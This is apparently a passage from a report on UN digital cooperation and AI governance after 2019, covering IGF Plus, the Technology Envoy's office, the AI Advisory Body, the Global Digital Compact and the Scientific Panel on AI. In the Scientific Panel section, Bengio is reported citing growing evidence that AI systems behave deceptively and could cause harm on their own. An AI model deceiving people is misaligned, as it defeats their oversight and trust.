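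Guterres promised to appoint the Technology Envoy in 2021 but gave no date for the advisory body. In December 2020, when the body was still only a proposal, Fabrizio Hochschild spoke at a Tsinghua University forum on AI governance and repeated the complaint that many AI initiatives had no representation from the global South (*Opening Remarks by Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild at the 2020 Tsinghua University*, 2020). He suggested that standards and bans might not be enough, and that AI researchers could take something like doctors' Hippocratic oath, an idea he credited to both the Panel and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The UN formed the advisory body in October 2023, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024).

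### Why IGF Plus gained support

The Panel acknowledged in *Mechanisms for Global Digital Cooperation* that it had left the choice between its three governance models open partly because its members disagreed about them. By June 2020 Guterres saw "momentum" behind IGF Plus, the plan to expand the existing Internet Governance Forum, but he did not formally choose it. Some people still wanted to examine the other two models, and governments were considering a national or regional trial of distributed co-governance, in which voluntary networks would write norms.

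Germany and the United Arab Emirates reported in a July draft of *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020) that IGF Plus had "by far the most support" because people wanted to build on what existed, avoid duplication and keep the structure simple. The IGF already had a secretariat, a trust fund and an annual meeting, while the other models would have needed new networks or tracks. Supporters of distributed co-governance liked its use of specialised networks, and some people valued the digital commons model's emphasis on norms. The two governments proposed adding both features to IGF Plus.

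The champions' consultations reached more than 100 countries and produced over 30 written contributions, but many participants had a stake in the IGF. The champions held discussions at its Berlin meeting, and the round table included members of its Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which plans the annual programme. National and regional versions of the IGF also ran a survey in spring 2020 that focused on IGF Plus, according to *NEWS on the Follow up Process on Digital Cooperation* from EuroDIG, the European forum on internet governance. The result is good evidence that people involved in the IGF wanted to improve it, but weaker evidence that they would have rejected the other models after an equally thorough discussion.

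Guterres supported seven changes to the IGF, which he intended to carry out "as appropriate". The IGF would concentrate on a few policy issues, hold sessions for ministers or members of parliament, and build stronger links with its regional and youth meetings. It would also connect its work between annual meetings to the Roadmap's other priorities, raise money more reliably and become more visible. The most important change was a new high-level body to deal with urgent issues and pass the IGF's proposals to institutions that could make decisions. This was close to what the Internet Society had wanted in 2019.

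The version of IGF Plus that gained support was less ambitious than the Panel's. Guterres's list did not include the Policy Incubator, which would have helped draft proposals for regulation. The champions' draft favoured strengthening the IGF's existing "dynamic coalitions" over creating an incubator. The Internet Governance Project had made a similar argument about another part of the Panel's plan. The champions wanted to keep the Cooperation Accelerator and to have the IGF produce policy recommendations, although some participants preferred the IGF to remain purely a place for discussion.

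The proposed high-level body was more controversial. Some participants feared that stronger leadership would make the IGF less flexible and bottom-up, and others suggested giving the existing advisory group more authority. The champions replied that the new body could be small and include members from every sector, while the advisory group continued to organise meetings. This reduced the overlap between the two bodies but did not settle which would have more influence over the agenda. In March 2021 EuroDIG was still asking Europeans whether IGF Plus should have such a body.

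Money was the other unresolved problem. The champions wrote that without reliable funding "there will be no IGF+". They suggested professional fundraising, larger contributions from technology companies and possibly a membership fee, with exemptions for small organisations and poorer countries. Relying more on companies could give those companies more influence, so the champions wanted the IGF to publish where its money came from.

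Guterres had backed the seven changes before the champions finished their work. They presented the final options paper to him on 3 September 2020, as EuroDIG (2020) reported. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Grasping the opportunities of digital technology* (2020), Guterres was then to appoint a special representative to put the recommendations into practice.

### The 75th anniversary declaration

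The Roadmap mentioned the UN's 75th anniversary but did not promise the Panel's Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation, which was to set out shared values, principles and goals.

The General Assembly adopted its anniversary declaration on 21 September 2020, and one of its 12 commitments is "We will improve digital cooperation". Governments agreed that everyone should have safe and affordable digital access, that trust and security should remain a priority, and that the UN could provide a platform for them to discuss these subjects with others. This put the Panel's central term into a text that all member states had accepted, which neither the Panel nor Guterres could do alone. But the commitment was one paragraph in a declaration about all of the UN's work, and it did not include detailed principles or choose a governance model. Companies and civil society were not parties to the declaration.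 The governments also asked Guterres to report back by September 2021 with recommendations for carrying out the declaration as a whole.

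## What the UN built afterwards, 2021 to 2026

Guterres created the Technology Envoy post and the AI advisory body he had promised in the Roadmap. But the first envoy lasted five days, and the advisory body did not start work until late 2023. By then, governments were negotiating a broader agreement on digital technology, and the UN's present AI institutions come from that agreement.

### The Technology Envoy and its successor office

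In January 2021 Guterres gave the envoy's post to Fabrizio Hochschild, who had coordinated the follow-up to the Panel. He was to lead the work on the Roadmap, according to the UN's appointment notice, *Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile*. Five days later Guterres put him on leave. Three women had accused him of harassment and abuse of authority, according to sources cited in Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021). Guterres said he had not known about the accusations when he made the appointment, but POLITICO found that at least one of his senior staff had known more than a month earlier that complaints were coming.

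The UN dismissed Hochschild in January 2022 after a year-long investigation and gave no reasons, citing confidentiality. He said reports of sexual harassment "did not hold up in the investigation" and apologised to those who had found him an overbearing supervisor. In a letter that AP reported, 33 current and former colleagues called the dismissal disproportionate and said it concerned how he managed his staff.

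These events delayed the project, though they had nothing to do with the Roadmap's merits. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general, served as acting envoy until June 2022, when Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022). Gill had co-led the Panel's secretariat.

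Of everything the UN created later, the envoy's post has the clearest link to the Panel. The UN's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* begins its history with the Panel's 2019 report and quotes the report's list of things an envoy might do, including spotting problems early, coordinating the UN's work on technology, advising the Secretary-General, and helping governments and companies comply with agreed norms.

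In paragraph 72 of the 2024 Global Digital Compact, member states asked for a full office, as CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* records. The General Assembly agreed to one that December, and the envoy's team became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025. The office's press release (UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, 2025) lists five tasks. Four largely repeat what the Panel or the Roadmap wanted from an envoy: to be the UN's contact point on technology, host discussions, advise senior officials and coordinate UN agencies. The fifth is to follow up the Compact, including its decisions on AI. The list no longer includes helping others comply with norms.

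The main gain was political support. Governments had asked for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whereas Guterres had created the envoy's post himself, and a later Secretary-General could have let it lapse. Gill became head of the office with the title of Special Envoy, and still held that post when he spoke at its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* in September.

### The AI Advisory Body

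Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2023, more than three years after proposing it. The UN's call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, and the body's final report both attribute the idea to the Roadmap. The timing probably had more to do with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. In *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (United Nations, 2023), Guterres spoke of a year of "extraordinary advance" in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators, and of an app that had shown him giving a speech in flawless Chinese, which he does not speak.

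The new body worked much as the Panel had. It had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity and published an interim report before the final one, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. The members broadly agreed with the final text but did not each have to endorse every point. None of the Panel's 20 members joined, but Gill and Jaan Tallinn did. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had helped lead the AI round table before the Roadmap.

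The final report came out on 19 September 2024. It identified gaps in representation, coordination and implementation, and the first two were also the first two gaps in the Roadmap's section on AI. Its seven main proposals were:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue on AI governance
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network to help countries develop AI skills and capacity
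- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI data
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The standards exchange came closest to Recommendation 3C, in which the Panel called for audits and certification. It would have helped people compare standards without requiring companies to meet any of them. The members also discussed an international AI agency but did not propose one.

### The Global Digital Compact

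The Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted by consensus in September 2024, is the closest equivalent to the Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation that the Panel wanted.

The Panel's report connects to the Global Digital Compact indirectly, through the Roadmap and then the UN's 75th anniversary declaration. Guterres responded to the declaration in 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed the Compact. In the UN's 2023 policy brief for the negotiations, *A Global Digital Compact*, he made AI one of three urgent subjects, along with internet access and online safety. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies recounts most of these steps, and its *Who we are* dates the UN's "digital cooperation mandate" to the Panel's appointment in 2018. That gives the Panel too much credit, because it could only advise, and the UN had been convening governments and others on internet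 policy since the 2003 summit.

The Panel had hoped for a joint commitment by governments, companies and civil society, but governments alone negotiated the Compact, and others can only endorse it. The Compact is not legally binding. Unlike the Panel's report, however, it is an agreement between governments, and it committed them to create two AI bodies.

Both of those bodies resemble proposals by the AI Advisory Body. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US research and advocacy group, credit its final report with helping to bring them about. This is doubtful, because the final report appeared only days before governments adopted the Compact. The interim report of December 2023 is a likelier influence because, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board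 to Support AI Governance*, Guterres had asked for early recommendations to feed into the negotiations.

### The Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up both bodies on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Guterres proposed them after an open call, and no more than two could share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the US delegation argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate.

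The members first met in person in Madrid in April and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Hickok and colleagues write that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel on AI, pointed to growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively. He said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that scientists cannot yet rule out a catastrophe as AI becomes more capable, whether through human misuse or caused by the AI itself. Recommendation 3C had not dealt with AI that causes such harm on its own.

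The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, led by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments, companies, academics and civil society discussed access to AI, safety, and how to make different countries' rules work together. At the meeting, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for AI capacity-building, a global fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. The network and the fund match proposals by the AI Advisory Body. The environmental initiative takes up a subject he had raised in the Roadmap.

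The table compares the bodies with the Panel.

| Body | Members | Task | Origin according to the UN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Panel, 2018–2019 | 20, appointed by Guterres | Recommend ways to cooperate on all digital technology | Guterres's own initiative |
| AI Advisory Body, 2023–2024 | 39, appointed by Guterres | Recommend how to govern AI internationally | The Roadmap |
| Scientific Panel on AI, since 2025 | 40, appointed by the General Assembly | Assess the evidence on AI each year, without prescribing policy | The Compact |
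| Global Dialogue, since 2025 | Open to all governments and other interested groups | Discuss AI governance and share experience | The Compact |

The Panel had to assess the technology, consult widely and recommend policy within a year. The UN has since divided up that work, so scientists assess AI while governments and others discuss what to do about it. The split should make it harder to dismiss the science as the opinion of a few well-connected people, but no permanent body now has the job of drafting proposals.

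On their websites, neither the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nor the United Nations' Global Dialogue traces its origin further back than the Compact. At the Geneva meeting, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), one of the groups that had criticised the High-level Panel's membership in 2018, said it was "rare to find a truly blank slate" and urged delegates to learn from earlier forums, including the IGF (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, 2026). He said people were still trying to get digital governance right when they came under pressure to leap ahead to AI.

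### Digital public goods, the IGF and autonomous weapons

Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank, founded the Digital Public Goods Alliance after the Panel recommended such an alliance. It keeps a public register of open-source software, data and other digital tools that meet its standard, so that a health ministry, for example, can adopt an existing records system instead of commissioning one. Governments included commitments on digital public goods in the Compact. The Alliance is probably the Panel's most direct practical result, though Norway, whose minister sat on the Panel, was well placed to make it happen.

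IGF Plus has had a more mixed history. In August 2022 Guterres appointed the first members of the IGF Leadership Panel, the high-level body he had proposed in the Roadmap. The Just Net Coalition, a network of campaign groups, had asked him to drop the idea, fearing that large technology companies would gain too much influence. The first chair was Vinton Cerf, the Google executive who had served on the High-level Panel. His deputy was Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel on AI with Bengio.

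The General Assembly made the IGF's mandate permanent in December 2025, when it reviewed the results of the 2003 and 2005 summits. Before that, it had renewed the mandate for five or ten years at a time. The IGF still makes no binding decisions, and the UN has not set up the Policy Incubator, the part of the Panel's plan that would have drafted rules.

On autonomous weapons, the Panel endorsed a position that Guterres already held. In March 2019, three months before its report, he told government experts that international law should prohibit machines that can kill without human involvement. In 2023 he asked governments to agree a treaty by 2026. Government experts have kept discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where Gill once chaired the talks, and the General Assembly has passed resolutions on the subject. But on 24 November 2026 Guterres was still calling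 on governments to start negotiations. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council that humans must always keep control over life-and-death decisions, and that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with people alone.

### What the Panel's leaders and members did next

Gill is the main personal link between the Panel and the UN's current work on AI. Besides running the envoy's office and its successor, he sat on the AI Advisory Body and, as envoy, on the IGF Leadership Panel. This gave the UN continuity, but it also means that one of the Panel's former directors runs the office now telling the Panel's history.

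Jovan Kurbalija, the other head of the secretariat, returned to DiploFoundation, where he still works on digital and AI governance. Marina Kaljurand entered the European Parliament in July 2019 and was a member when it passed the EU's AI Act in 2024.

The co-chairs have been much less visible in this field. In October 2020 Jack Ma criticised Chinese financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai. Regulators soon halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he founded, and he largely withdrew from public life for several years. Melinda French Gates, as she is now known, left the Gates Foundation in 2024 and has concentrated on causes affecting women and families.

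### Should the UN have a central role in AI?

Supporters of a central role for the UN mainly cite its membership. Emrys Schoemaker, who works at the UN's university, points out in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026) that most other arrangements choose their members. These include the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct, a US-led group on the AI supply chain called Pax Silica, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. A country with minerals, chips or a large market can bargain its way in, but one with little to offer has to accept others' terms for standards and computing power. Such a country at least has a seat at the UN, though Schoemaker concedes that many governments lack the experts or travel money to use it.

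Hickok and colleagues add that the UN can base AI policy on human rights, and cite the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. Ressa argues more simply that no country can deal with the technology on its own.

Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). US policy was different under President Joe Biden, when the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024 and joined the consensus on the Compact that September.

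China favours cooperation through the UN, at least in public. In November 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts, and called for unity among states, according to People's Daily Online's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). But China does not depend on the UN to promote its views, because it also has its new organisation in Shanghai.

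There are also practical objections. The UN cannot inspect a company's models or make it stop training one. Its forums are slow, and many other AI initiatives already exist. Bengio, for instance, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that some 30 countries support. The most serious difficulty is that almost all the leading developers are in the United States and China, a fact the Estonian co-chair of the Global Dialogue noted. An agreement that either country rejected would not cover many of the most powerful systems.

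These objections are strong against the UN as a regulator but weaker against its current work. A government with no AI researchers can use the Scientific Panel on AI's report whether or not the United States voted for it, and the UN can train officials in 20 countries without Chinese or American consent. Schoemaker suggests that the UN, within its powers, also have governments review each other's digital policies, as they already do with human rights records. This would put some pressure on governments without a treaty, but would work poorly on any that refused to take part.

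### The position in December 2026

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight. He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

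The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel on AI for this, and that companies building AI must be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are. Independent testing would revive the High-level Panel's call for audits, which Guterres had left out of the Roadmap's main text. It would also go further than the High-level Panel, which had not asked for checks specifically on the risks of the most advanced systems.

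He will leave office before it is complete, because his term ends on 31 December. By 4 December the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led the latest with 11 votes of encouragement from the 15 members, but two of the five countries with a veto opposed her, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The UN has not said what would happen if the deadlock lasted into January 2027, though some diplomats have speculated that an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker.

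Whoever takes over will soon face the second Global Dialogue on AI, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and a review of the Compact, which governments must hold the same year. The President of the General Assembly will appoint diplomats to run the review, who will have to decide how much it covers. Schoemaker wants them to look at all the competing arrangements for governing AI, including those outside the UN. A narrower review would check only whether governments have kept the promises they made in 2024.
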